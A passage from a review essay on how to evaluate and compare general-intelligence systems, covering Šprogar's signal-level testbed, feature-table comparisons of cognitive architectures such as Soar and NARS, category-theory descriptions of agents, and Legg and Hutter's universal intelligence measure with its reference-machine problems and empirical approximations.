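Matej Šprogar, a computer scientist at the University of Maribor, thinks that tests built on language or pictures start at too late a stage. People gave words their meanings, and a machine can use words skilfully without having connected them to anything. His Artificial General Intelligence Testbed, described in *AGITB* (Šprogar, 2026), therefore tests learning at the level of signals. It gives a system a sequence of ten-bit inputs, and after each one the system must predict the next. The system is not told whether the bits stand for pixels, sounds, feedback from a motor or something else.

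The system has to meet twelve requirements, each with its own automatic test:

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Uninformed start | Every copy begins in the same state and knows nothing about its environment |
| Determinism | The same state and input always lead to the same next state |
| Trace | Each input leaves a permanent mark, so the system never returns to an earlier state |
| Time | The order of the inputs makes a difference to the state |
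| Refractory period | The system can learn a repeating sequence only if no bit is on twice in a row |
| Saturation | It cannot learn everything, but can always learn an allowed sequence of two inputs |
| Temporal adaptability | It can learn sequences of different lengths |
| Content sensitivity | Some sequences take longer to learn than others of the same length |
| Context sensitivity | Past experience affects how long learning takes |
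| Denoising | It repairs a damaged input in a familiar sequence better than a constant guess would |
| Generalisation | It predicts inputs it has not yet seen better than chance |
| Real-time response | Every update finishes within a fixed time |

Several of these come from biology. The refractory period, for example, reflects the fact that a nerve cell cannot fire again immediately after it has fired. Šprogar defends the borrowing by arguing that systems of neurons are the only ones known to support a broad range of mental abilities.

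Most tests compare copies of the system with one another, so the testbed needs no human baseline. A system must pass all twelve tests, and it fails a test if it fails even one of 5,000 repetitions. Memorising the answers is impractical. Over seven steps, a bit that can't be on twice in a row has 34 possible patterns, so ten such bits have 34¹⁰, or about two quadrillion.

Some individual requirements are easy to meet without intelligence. An internal counter that increases by one with each input satisfies "trace". A program that always predicts ten zeros would meet Šprogar's definition of generalisation, because the refractory period keeps the ones in the minority. Šprogar accepts that simple programs can pass individual tests and bases the argument on the combination of tests. Passing all twelve would still not make a system an AGI, since the testbed does not test reasoning, abstraction or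 language. Šprogar regards the requirements as probable preconditions for general intelligence.

The evidence that they are hard to meet together is weak. Šprogar rules out most existing systems by argument, without running them. Language models fail the first requirement because they have already learned from huge amounts of text, and conventional symbolic programs fail it because their rules contain the programmer's assumptions. For the practical trial, Šprogar asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to write a program that would pass. None of their programs did, even after several attempts with improved prompts. This tested the chatbots as programmers, and coding agents are improving so quickly that newer ones may not repeat a failure reported in January 2026.

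Human adults also fail the first requirement, as Šprogar acknowledges, because they have a lifetime of experience. Only a brain at the earliest stage of development might qualify, and nobody can compare the internal states of two such brains.

### Which architectures could take part?

Hendrycks and colleagues' tasks require an agent to understand English, pictures and sound. To test ONA, the NARS implementation, someone would have to translate the questions into its formal language, and translating many of them would mean solving most of the problem. Even a language model's result depends on the format. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they get a written description of each puzzle instead of the image.

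GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 raises the same difficulty. Ten of the 30 points came from visual and auditory processing, in which GPT-4 scored zero because it accepted neither images nor audio. New inputs make a product more useful, but an engineer can attach a camera and a microphone to almost any architecture. Fourati's method would make the problem worse, because an agent with full marks for nine abilities and a zero for auditory processing would score below 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 90%.

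DeepMind's framework is in principle open to more kinds of system. Burnell and colleagues judge what a system accomplishes, not how it works, so a Soar agent is as eligible as a neural network. But they chose the tasks and the human sample to show how close a system is to educated adults. If a Soar agent and a NARS agent both did worse than everyone in the sample, both would be at the bottom of the scale, however much they differed. Likewise, two systems that did better than everyone would both be at the top. A percentile of human performance therefore fails Rohrer's criterion of range at both ends.

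Šprogar's testbed selects for the opposite kind of system. It excludes trained language models, the strongest kind of general agent in existence, while a system that starts with no beliefs could at least attempt the test. NARS might be a natural candidate because its inference rules are not specific to any environment, but whether it counts as uninformed depends on how one reads the first requirement. Šprogar allows a system the built-in biases it needs to learn, but also argues that a symbolic program's rules are prior knowledge. The test checks only that all copies start in the same state. Šprogar reports no trial of NARS, Soar or AERA.

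### What the scores say about learning and design

These tests differ quite sharply on Wang's distinction between how well a system performs now and how fast it improves with experience. Most of the points in Hendrycks and colleagues' test are for present skill. The clearest exceptions are long-term memory storage, worth 10%, and the card-sorting task, worth 1%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, credits the framework with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so nobody can quietly drop those at which a favoured system does badly. It adds that the framework covers many domains but does not require a system to cope with new conditions.

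Burnell and colleagues make learning one of their ten faculties and divide it into six kinds, including learning by watching others and learning from reward. Learning is one of the areas where they found existing tests inadequate. In Šprogar's testbed, by contrast, a system can rely only on what it learns during the test.

None of the three isolates what an architecture contributes. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the complete system with its built-in tools, because developers often keep the inner workings secret and the parts may be impossible to separate. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, as though a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. Tools can also change what a task measures. If the system can search the internet, a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching. The choice of harness can have a large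 effect on scores. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the interactive ARC-AGI-3 test with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

Šprogar's tests can help developers by showing which requirement a system violates. But the requirements of determinism and permanent traces are design choices. A system that breaks either one fails even if it learns faster than every system that obeys both. A fail therefore shows that a design departs from Šprogar's theory of intelligence, but not whether the design is worse.

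Other researchers have so far mainly borrowed from these proposals for their own work. Fourati recalculated Hendrycks and colleagues' published scores without grading any new model on their tasks. *Gubernaut* (2026) presents a software layer that regulates simulated emotion in language-model agents. It sorts the layer's effects under DeepMind's ten faculties but relies on its own tests. Its experiments compare the same agent with the layer switched on and off, keeping the language model and the conversation constant. The difference estimates what the layer adds. DeepMind's protocol would provide such an estimate only if evaluators ran it on both versions.

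## How are architectures compared by hand?

A test needs a running agent that can take it. To compare architectures by hand, a reviewer needs only a description of each design, and can therefore include agents that could never share a test and designs that nobody has built. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the features that a generally intelligent system should have.
2. Read each architecture's papers and, where possible, its code.
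3. Fill in a table with a row for each architecture and a column for each feature.
4. Argue from the gaps: decide which missing features matter, and whether anyone could add them without rebuilding the system.

In an early version of this approach, *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird first set out what any cognitive architecture must provide, then used Soar and Act*, a forerunner of ACT-R, to illustrate these requirements. The order matters because a reviewer who starts with a favourite system is likely to list the features it happens to have.

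### Twelve requirements

*Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI* (Laird and Wray, 2010) derives twelve requirements for an architecture from the eight characteristics of environments, tasks and agents that the 2009 roadmap workshop adopted. For example, an agent with limited computing power in a quickly changing world must sometimes act before it has finished reasoning. The table lists the requirements roughly as Adams and colleagues worded them, with an example of what each might mean for a household robot.

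| | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | New tasks do not require reprogramming | Its owner can teach it to iron without calling an engineer |
| R1 | A symbol system | It can combine "cup", "behind" and "kettle" to describe a place |
| R2 | Modality-specific knowledge | It remembers how a room looks and how the doorbell sounds |
| R3 | Large bodies of diverse knowledge | It knows about recipes, plumbing and the family's habits |
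| R4 | Knowledge with different levels of generality | It knows that cups break and that this cup has a crack |
| R5 | Diverse levels of knowledge | It can work on tasks it knows well and on tasks it barely knows |
| R6 | Beliefs independent of current perception | It knows there is milk in the closed fridge |
| R7 | Rich, hierarchical control knowledge | It treats boiling water as a step in making tea, and making tea as a step in making breakfast |
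| R8 | Meta-cognitive knowledge | It realises that it doesn't know where the fuse box is |
| R9 | Bounded and unbounded deliberation | It catches a falling plate at once but can spend an hour planning a party |
| R10 | Diverse, comprehensive learning | It learns facts, skills and what happened on a particular day |
| R11 | Incremental, online learning | It learns from each job while it carries on working |

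Laird and Wray consider these requirements necessary but probably not sufficient, so an architecture could meet all twelve and still fall short of human-level intelligence. They also warn that a design that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the others without losing what it already has. Counting the requirements each architecture meets can therefore mislead, because one that meets nine may be harder to extend than one that meets six.

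### Soar and NARS on the checklist

Soar and NARS both clearly meet R11, because Soar can add rules and NARS can revise its beliefs while running. Assessing other requirements depends more on the reviewer's judgement.

Whether Soar and NARS meet R0 depends on what counts as reprogramming. Both systems keep the same structure from task to task and take on new tasks as new content. But if a developer has to write Soar rules or Narsese statements for a task by hand, a reviewer must decide whether that is teaching or programming. The result also depends on which version of R0 the reviewer uses. Laird and Wray's original was "Fixed structure for all tasks". Adams and colleagues changed it so that an agent may restructure itself, as long as no programmer does it. A design that rewrites itself can therefore meet the new version even though it fails the original.

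On R2, Soar has a component for visual information. Thórisson and Helgason reviewed both systems in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (2012) and wrote that NARS does not address sensing and movement. Wang disagreed in a commentary on their review, published in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy: Commentary and Response* (edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin, 2012). According to Wang, NARS can represent perceptual patterns and actions as ordinary terms and reason about them with its usual rules. On a strict reading, NARS still fails R2 because it has no special form for visual knowledge, though Wang regards this uniform treatment as part of the design.

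On R8, Soar can hold a record of its own reasoning in working memory, which makes some introspection possible. The answer for NARS depends on which version is assessed. Thórisson and Helgason found that it could not yet reason about its own performance, but Wang replied that they had relied mostly on a 2006 description. A newer version could carry out "mental operations" that temporarily change its internal state, and could learn strategies for regulating itself.

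R9 can be read as requiring a system to think longer about harder questions or to answer within a time limit. Soar can think longer about harder questions by opening subproblems within subproblems, but it has no built-in mechanism that makes it answer before a deadline. NARS divides its time among competing tasks and improves its answers gradually, so it can offer its best answer so far at any moment.

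A generous reviewer can give both architectures all five of these ticks. A strict reviewer can withhold R0 and R9 from Soar, and R0 and R2 from NARS. A strict reviewer who has only the older papers would also withhold R8 from NARS.

### Nine architectures and an imaginary robot

Thórisson and Helgason organised their review around autonomy. They call a system autonomous if it copes with unforeseen changes in its tasks and surroundings by learning, and gets better at achieving its goals. A washing machine, which runs without help once started, is only automatic.

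To make the idea concrete, they imagined an exploration robot that might go to Mars, the Sahara, the Amazon jungle or the deep sea. Neither the robot nor its makers know the destination in advance. It starts with some general knowledge and with high-level goals such as exploring and surviving. Thórisson and Helgason asked what its mind would need and arrived at four dimensions:

- *Real time.* The passage of time in the world must influence what the system does, because some threats leave only seconds to react.
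- *Resource management.* When data arrive faster than the system can process them, it must concentrate on what matters.
- *Learning.* Its performance must improve with experience.
- *Meta-learning.* It must be able to improve the way it learns and controls itself.

They gave each architecture up to five points per dimension and added them up, for a maximum of 20.

| Architecture | Main idea | Total |
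|---|---|---|
| Ikon Flux | Starts from a small hand-written specification and builds and revises its own models | 17 |
| CLARION | Learns skills in neural networks and derives explicit rules from them | 15 |
| LIDA | Pieces of information compete, and the winner goes out to the whole system | 15 |
| NARS | Reasons from evidence with too little knowledge and computing power | 15 |
| OSCAR | Draws conclusions that it can withdraw when it learns more | 9 |
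| Ymir | Runs layers at different speeds to hold face-to-face conversations | 8 |
| Soar | Matches rules to the situation and opens subproblems when it gets stuck | 7 |
| AKIRA | Lets many small modules compete for computing power | 7 |
| ACT-R | Models human thought with rules and small memory buffers | 6 |

Soar's low total comes largely from an argument about its basic cycle. Soar takes in new information once per cycle and is designed on the assumption that it can always process everything that arrives. Opening a subproblem can make a cycle much longer, so the exploration robot would in effect pause to work on one while the danger approached. Extra processors would not help much, because the main cycle proceeds one step at a time. Thórisson and Helgason concluded that Soar cannot, in principle, operate in real time. They did not test by experiment how often it would be too slow.

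They concluded more broadly that designers tend to neglect time and limited resources, and that these are hard to add to a finished system. They also doubted that people could ever write a program as complex as a human-level AGI by hand. They recommended what they call *constructivist* AI, in which a system directs its own growth, and found that Ikon Flux came closest to this.

That result should be treated with caution. An architecture can reach 17 points across the four dimensions only by getting the maximum in at least one, since four scores of 4 make 16. The review's rules reserve the maximum for strong demonstrated results. Yet Thórisson and Helgason acknowledged that nobody had rigorously evaluated the principles of Ikon Flux, and they called its score merely indicative. They also had a stake in it, because Ikon Flux came from their university and was a main influence on AERA, which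 they were helping to develop. But they did not favour everything from their own group, since Ymir, which Thórisson also designed, scored only 8.

### The designers reply

The Duch and colleagues collection contains nine commentaries, two of them from people whose systems were in the table. Ryan McCall and Stan Franklin, who work on LIDA, disputed the statement that available resources do not affect its processing. They said that an urgent situation is more likely to get LIDA's attention, and that a timer can make it stop deliberating and decide. They also corrected a confusion between LIDA's operating cycle and a "tick", a much smaller unit of time in the software. Thórisson and Helgason thanked them for the clarifications.

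Wang's commentary shows why even a correct description may be hard to score. Suppose system A has an inference rule built into its program, while system B stores the same rule as an ordinary belief. Both improve the rule in the same way after the same experience. A reviewer would credit A with meta-learning and B only with learning. Wang considers it unfair to call A more autonomous on these grounds.

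McCall and Franklin asked for a clearer definition of meta-learning and for evidence that a system benefits from changing its own architecture while it runs. A bad change could leave it unable to work. Thórisson and Helgason answered that their description was precise enough for a comparison, and that a system can simulate a change before making it. They said forthcoming results from AERA would show this.

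Other commentators questioned the choice of autonomy, or of these four parts of it. Vassilis Cutsuridis, a researcher at King's College London, compared the approach to building a house from the roof down, because it scores real-time operation before addressing how a system perceives, remembers or plans. Thórisson and Helgason replied that they had never called those abilities less important, and that a system designed without considering time limits may be extremely hard to fix later. Włodzisław Duch pointed out that a program that searches scientific journals and builds models from the results needs to plan and understand, but does not need real-time operation, which accounts for a quarter of the available points.

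Rohrer's commentary described a show of hands at a 2009 meeting on biologically inspired cognitive architectures. The audience had to choose between a system that equals people in every area but explains nothing about the brain, and one that models every aspect of the brain but can do nothing. About half chose each. Rohrer called the poll unscientific and the choice a false dichotomy, but the split suggests why many ACT-R users would not mind its last place. Thórisson and Helgason acknowledge that ACT-R has a different purpose, which is to model human thought.

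Thórisson and Helgason replied that none of the commentators had challenged their core points or main conclusions. That is fair for their claim that real-time operation and limited resources matter, which Wang and several others agreed with, but it understates the challenge to their ranking. The objections to the entries for LIDA and NARS, and to the definition of meta-learning, all bear on the scores.

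### Larger sets of systems

Nine systems are a small part of the field. Engadget's *The evolution of cognitive architecture will deliver human-like AI* reports that a 2010 survey found more than two dozen cognitive architectures under active study. Thórisson and Helgason refer readers to Alexei Samsonovich's 2010 catalogue for a complete overview. Fan and Lan's comparison covers about sixty systems, including language-model agents.

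A reviewer comparing many systems has to rely on short descriptions. Applying the twelve requirements to sixty systems would take 720 judgements, and Thórisson and Helgason needed a page or more to justify four judgements about Soar. The reviewer of a large set is also even less likely than Thórisson and Helgason were to notice that a paper is out of date.

Language-model agents are also harder to fit into a feature table. To check whether Soar can remember past events, a reviewer can look for its episodic memory, which is a separate component. In a language model, an ability such as recognising its own ignorance (R8) may be spread across billions of weights, with no component devoted to it. A reviewer who looks only for components would wrongly mark R8 as missing. The reviewer could question the model instead, but that would be testing a particular trained agent, and the next model in the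 same scaffold may answer differently.

### Features that exist on paper

Comparison by hand is most useful for finding a missing mechanism. If Soar did badly in a simulated jungle, its developers could not tell why from the score alone. With the argument about its cycle, they could identify a specific cause and predict when the trouble should appear. The method also works for the incomputable AIXI and for new designs whose builders want to find faults before spending years on them.

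The reviewer often has to take the designers' word for what a system can do. Ron Sun, who created CLARION, told Thórisson and Helgason that its potential for real-time processing was much greater than the published material suggested. Readers cannot check a rating based on such a statement, but a reviewer who ignores it may underrate the system. McCall and Franklin defended LIDA by writing that it had long implemented deliberation "at least conceptually", which does not specify how much of the mechanism ran in software.

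A feature may do less than its name suggests. AKIRA learns by strengthening the links between modules that succeed, but only programmers can add modules, so it cannot solve a problem that no combination of the existing ones solves. Thórisson and Helgason therefore rated its learning as partial, whereas a yes-or-no table would record it as present. In *Architectural factors for intelligence in autonomous systems*, López, Sanz and Hernández describe an architecture as a substrate for intelligent behaviour in a particular task. On this view, a list of features describes what an agent has to work with, and only its behaviour on the task can show whether that is enough.

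Reviewers could make their tables more reliable by having two people fill them in separately and reporting how often they agree. Thórisson and Helgason report no such check. Such a check would show which features are too vague to score, but not errors in a paper that both people had read.

### Architectures as wiring diagrams

Many disagreements about feature tables come from loosely defined words such as "learning" and "modular". De los Riscos and colleagues want to replace them with definitions from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects, the arrows between them, and how the arrows combine. Here the objects are the kinds of thing that pass through an agent, such as states and actions, and the arrows are components that turn some of these into others. Each architecture has three layers.

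The *syntax* layer specifies which components exist, what goes in and out of each, and how they connect. For example, two robots that cross a city to the same café every day could use the same learning rule but differ in syntax. One treats traffic, weather and time of day as a single block of information. The other makes separate predictions from each, so when it arrives late it can correct only the prediction that was wrong.

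The *knowledge* layer specifies what kinds of knowledge an agent can hold and what it can do with them. For example, two doctors may follow the same routine of examining, treating and checking the result. When a treatment begins to fail, one can conclude that what seemed to be one disease is really two. The other can only lower the treatment's estimated success rate from 80% to 60%, and will never understand the new disease, however many patients come in.

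The *constraint* layer links the wiring to the knowledge and sets the laws that an agent must obey to count as an example of the architecture.

For ordinary reinforcement learning, the syntax layer has four types: the state *S*, the action *A*, the experience *E*, and the learned parameters *Θ*. Three components connect them, with ⊗ meaning "together with":

- Policy: *S* ⊗ *Θ* → *A*
- Interaction: *S* ⊗ *A* → *E*
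- Update: *Θ* ⊗ *E* → *Θ*

The agent chooses an action based on its current state and what it has learned, then uses the resulting experience to revise what it has learned. It keeps everything it retains in a single store, *Θ*. Four constraints distinguish this from other learning loops. The stored knowledge must amount to estimates of future reward, and the policy must use them. The updates must aim to make these estimates consistent from one step to the next, a condition known as the Bellman equation. The environment must have the Markov property.

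Causal reinforcement learning divides the store in two. One part, *Θ*π, holds what the agent knows about choosing actions, and the other, *Θ*c, is a model of cause and effect. Interaction stays the same, and the other components become:

- Policy: *S* ⊗ *Θ*π ⊗ *Θ*c → *A*
- Do: *Θ*c ⊗ *A* → *Θ*c
- Causal update: *Θ*c ⊗ *E* → *Θ*c
- Policy update: *Θ*π ⊗ *Θ*c ⊗ *E* → *Θ*π

The new component "Do" represents an intervention. An agent that has only watched the world may learn that rain often follows a falling barometer. To decide whether to push the needle down by hand, it has to know that doing so would not bring rain. A feature table would record only that the second architecture has a causal model, while the diagram also shows that the model influences both the choice of actions and the updating of the policy, and that the agent revises the model in a separate learning loop.

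As a check, de los Riscos and colleagues worked through Q-learning with a table of values. Suppose the estimate for turning left at a junction is 2. The agent turns left, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a place where the best estimate is 4. With a discount of 0.9 for future reward and a learning rate of 0.5, the new estimate is

2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 4 − 2) = 3.3

and every other entry stays the same. Their definition of an agent requires the two layers to match: updating the parameters and then reading off the knowledge must give the same result as reading off the knowledge and then updating it. The table passes this test, because its parameters and its knowledge are the same numbers. It also satisfies the four constraints, given standard assumptions about learning.

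A neural network generally fails the matching test because adjusting its weights to correct the estimate for one junction usually shifts the estimates for others. If applied strictly, the definition therefore excludes most modern reinforcement learners from the reinforcement-learning architecture. De los Riscos and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a looser kind of match, which they have not yet defined.

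Much of the comparison is also unfinished. The researchers have written out the full constraints only for ordinary reinforcement learning. They describe the constraints in words for causal reinforcement learning, AIXI, and schema-based learning, which keeps its knowledge in many small reusable units. They have withdrawn their first formal account of what it means for an architecture to have a property, and plan to replace it. They state as theorems that causal reinforcement learning can express strictly more than ordinary reinforcement learning and that AIXI cannot be split into independent modules, but they still have to write the proofs.

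For now, an informal table compares the designs' properties. It rates support for continual learning as "limited" in ordinary reinforcement learning, "partial" in the causal version, and "architectural" in schema-based learning. These ratings are judgements about potential, much like Thórisson and Helgason's points. The work plan includes a mathematical description of environments and experiments. The framework would need this before anyone could use it to predict which of two architectures will do better at a given task.

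## Can one formula score every agent?

Reviewers who compare two architectures using feature tables and wiring diagrams still have to judge how much each difference matters. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a formula that would replace this judgment by scoring any agent on its rewards in all the environments a computer could simulate. The formula needs no checklist, human sample or agreed set of tasks. However, nobody can compute the score, and the ranking of agents depends on a technical choice that has no agreed right answer.

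### The universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula expresses this definition in terms of actions, observations and rewards, which Hutter also used for AIXI. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and pays the agent a dollar if it has guessed the number of heads. Always guessing one head wins half the time with fair coins, but an agent that keeps count of past results can do better if the coins are biased. Each of their environments is a task-environment, because the rewards define the task.

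The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- *π* is the agent, defined by how likely it is to choose each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- *μ* is an environment, defined by how likely each observation and reward is after any such history.
- *E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
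- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment, from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description on a chosen *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program.
- *Υ*, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's score.

The formula covers infinitely many environments, so it cannot weight them all equally. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment gets 1/1,024 and an 11-bit one 1/2,048. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Nearly everyone would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but expecting 58 would seem unintelligent. The weights reward agents that,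 on average, expect simple patterns.

Nobody can compute this sum. Finding *K*(*μ*) requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those programs run forever, and no general procedure can identify them all. Even if every *K* were known, the agent would have to be tried in infinitely many environments.

Researchers can sometimes tell which of two simple agents scores higher without computing either score. Legg and Hutter argue that a basic learner, which records the action that brought the most reward after each observation, scores higher than both a random agent and a chess specialist such as Deep Blue. A learner that also remembers the previous turn does better, and one that looks two rewards ahead does better still. In a world modelled on a playground slide, climbing earns no reward, but sliding down afterwards earns sixteen times as much as resting at the bottom. Only the learner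 that looks ahead learns that climbing is worthwhile. AIXI has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter concede that it is usually difficult to prove which of two more complex agents scores higher, so the formula offers little direct help in choosing between Soar and NARS.

The measure is also strictly black-box. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether a high score comes from a clever algorithm or from an absurdly large table of stored answers. The score therefore describes an agent's behaviour, and an architecture can be scored only through the agents built on it.

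### The choice of reference machine

The length of a description depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B earns 0.3 and 0.8. On one reference machine, the environments have description lengths of 2 and 3 bits, which give them weights of ¼ and ⅛. On another, the lengths are 3 and 2 bits, so the weights swap.

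| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 × ¼ + 0.2 × ⅛ = 0.25 | 0.9 × ⅛ + 0.2 × ¼ = 0.1625 |
| Agent B | 0.3 × ¼ + 0.8 × ⅛ = 0.175 | 0.3 × ⅛ + 0.8 × ¼ = 0.2375 |

A wins on the first machine and B on the second, although neither agent has changed. Legg and Veness (2011) give a more realistic case in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. On a machine resembling the programming language Lisp, environments based on lists have short descriptions and so count for more. Environments with logical rules have the same advantage on a machine resembling Prolog, a language for logic. The Prolog-like machine might well favour a reasoner such as NARS.

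Changing the machine provably changes any Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This makes *K* a stable measure of very complex things, but it does little to keep the ranking stable. The weights depend exponentially on *K*, so a 10-bit translation program can change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that an agent's score can depend heavily on the universal machine used to weight the worlds. In one construction, 99.9% of the weight belongs to a world in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward ever. An agent that happens to choose correctly scores above 0.999 and any other scores below 0.001, regardless of their other abilities. The right choice of machine can bring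 any computable agent, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the top score. An AIXI agent designed for one machine can score almost zero on another.

Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. For any agent and a given rival, they can construct an environment that rewards the agent and punishes the rival. So if two agents' expected rewards differ in any environment, the first scores higher under some machine and the second scores higher under another. A claim that one agent is more intelligent than another under this formula must therefore name the machine. Leike and Hutter call the measure, which Hutter helped invent, "entirely subjective".

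Defenders can reply that such machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and they found that the order of their simple examples changed fairly little under natural choices. Legg and Veness add that AIXI would score well on any machine if it could practise on sample environments first, though they accept that the choice matters for more limited agents.

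This reply needs a definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter report that one attempt to derive it mathematically failed. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translations to and from a standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard. This rule may also fail to exclude the bad cases. One of Leike and Hutter's machines makes AIXI expect hell if it deviates from an arbitrary policy, so AIXI follows that policy as long as its expected reward stays above a set minimum. If the minimum is 0.001, this machine can imitate an ordinary one with a translation of about ten bits.

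Legg and Veness suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that an agent is as likely to meet a given challenge in the test as in life. The machine might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. This would be a sensible basis for a practical test, but it would be much harder to build and would measure fitness for our world instead of intelligence in general.

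### Too much weight on simple worlds

People who agree on a machine may still object to the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to judge decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weighting.

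Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, objects that an examiner would normally give hard problems at least as much weight as easy ones. A complex environment can also be easy. If it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, doing nothing is a perfect policy. Hernández-Orallo therefore proposes measuring a task's difficulty by the complexity of the policies that solve it acceptably, and deciding separately how much weight to give each level of difficulty.

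The model for this is the C-test, a set of letter sequences that Hernández-Orallo helped develop in the 1990s. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has a complexity of 12, because it interleaves a forward series with a backward one. In preliminary experiments, people's success was related to the calculated difficulty and to their results on IQ tests. But Hernández-Orallo accepts that the weight of each difficulty level depends on what the evaluator cares about.

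### Algorithmic IQ: a test made of random programs

Legg and Veness found a way to approximate the formula without calculating any complexities. If a computer writes a program by choosing each bit at random, a particular program of length *n* appears with probability 2^(−*n*). Short programs turn up more often, at a rate that stands in for the weights. An evaluator can therefore run an agent in *N* randomly written environments, record the rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, and take the ordinary average:

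Algorithmic IQ = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *N*

They used BF, a minimal programming language with eight commands, such as "increase this cell by one" and "move right". The test works as follows:

1. Write random commands, including an extra one that produces a random symbol, until an end marker comes up.
2. Delete pointless code, and discard programs that cannot both read the agent's actions and write a response.
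3. In each turn, give the program the agent's recent actions and run it. The first symbol it writes is the reward, scaled from −100 to +100, and the next is the observation.
4. Discard the program if it exceeds 1,000 steps in any turn. About 90% of programs stay within this limit.
5. Run each program twice, the second time with gains and losses reversed, so that an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

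Legg and Veness also used statistical shortcuts, such as concentrating on kinds of program that produce widely varying rewards and correcting the average for this. They tested six agents. In runs of 100,000 turns, the order from lowest to highest was:

1. *Random* chooses every action by chance.
2. *Freq* usually picks the action with the best average reward and ignores its observations.
3. *Q(0)* is basic Q-learning.
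4. *Q(λ)* is a more general form of Q-learning.
5. *HLQ(λ)* also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. *MC-AIXI* is a practical approximation to AIXI that learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

They had expected this order. They tried many parameter settings for the agents and reported the best, which makes the test fairer to each design than trying one arbitrary setting per agent.

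The agents' ranking also depended on the length of the run. MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its advantage in shorter runs, and the researchers' first attempts to fix this failed. The other agents kept their relative positions. Someone choosing between MC-AIXI and a Q-learner would therefore need to know how long the agent will have to learn, which a single score does not include.

Legg and Veness got much the same results when they changed the number of symbols, swapped the positions of reward and observation, or allowed more computing steps. These were all small variations on one reference machine, BF. They call their result a single data point, though they are somewhat encouraged that BF was the first machine they tried.

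A test that ranks agents in the expected order has passed a basic check, but its results are harder to interpret when experts disagree about the order in advance. No Soar or NARS agent took part. Many of the environments were also trivial. Almost 40% of the qualifying programs had ten symbols or fewer, and those with fewer than five did nothing interesting. By 30 symbols, many environments looked incomprehensible to the researchers, so if an agent failed in one, it would be hard to tell what the agent lacked.

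### People against a Q-learner

The ANYNT (Anytime Universal Intelligence) project at the Polytechnic University of Valencia aimed to create a test that both people and machines could take. Insa Cabrera explains in *Una arquitectura para la evaluación de sistemas inteligentes* (2010) that a universal test should work for humans, animals, robots and even groups. An "anytime" test should adapt to the speed and level of whoever takes it, give a rough estimate quickly, and improve it if there is more time. The theory came from *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010), and Insa Cabrera wrote software that generates random environments and scores an agent's behaviour in them.

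*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) added an interface for people and compared them with Q-learning. The test worlds had 3, 6 or 9 states with random connections between them. One state might give a reward and another a punishment, and these moved through the world along a fixed random path. The researchers estimated each world's complexity by compressing its description with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program.

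The people did no better than the Q-learner. This was troubling because the team had meant the comparison to check the test itself. In the master's thesis *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) set the condition that the difference in scores should match the real difference in intelligence. The Q-learner, with its table of estimated rewards, cannot follow a conversation or cook a meal, and hardly anyone would call it as intelligent as a person. Either the test failed to measure general intelligence, or the ordinary understanding of intelligence is badly wrong.

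Legg and Veness suspect that the environments caused this result, because simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. The environments also have so few states that they seem well suited to a learner that keeps a table. People are good at using what they know about objects, language and other people, and an abstract test designed to favour no species gives them little chance to do so.

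A defender of universal intelligence could accept the result. In 2007, Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether humans might score no higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in processing information from human senses. But a measure on which a table of numbers scores the same as a person does little to show which architecture is closest to human-level AGI. If the defender rejects the result instead, someone has to say which environments should have counted for more, which reopens the dispute about weights.

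The experiment is weaker evidence against Legg and Hutter's formula than it may seem. The ANYNT team did not sample its environments from all possible programs, and Legg and Veness consider its design a significant departure from the original measure. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that their results raised many questions about how to choose the distribution of environments. Hernández-Orallo, who took part in the project, later called the results limited.

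### Scoring breadth as a volume

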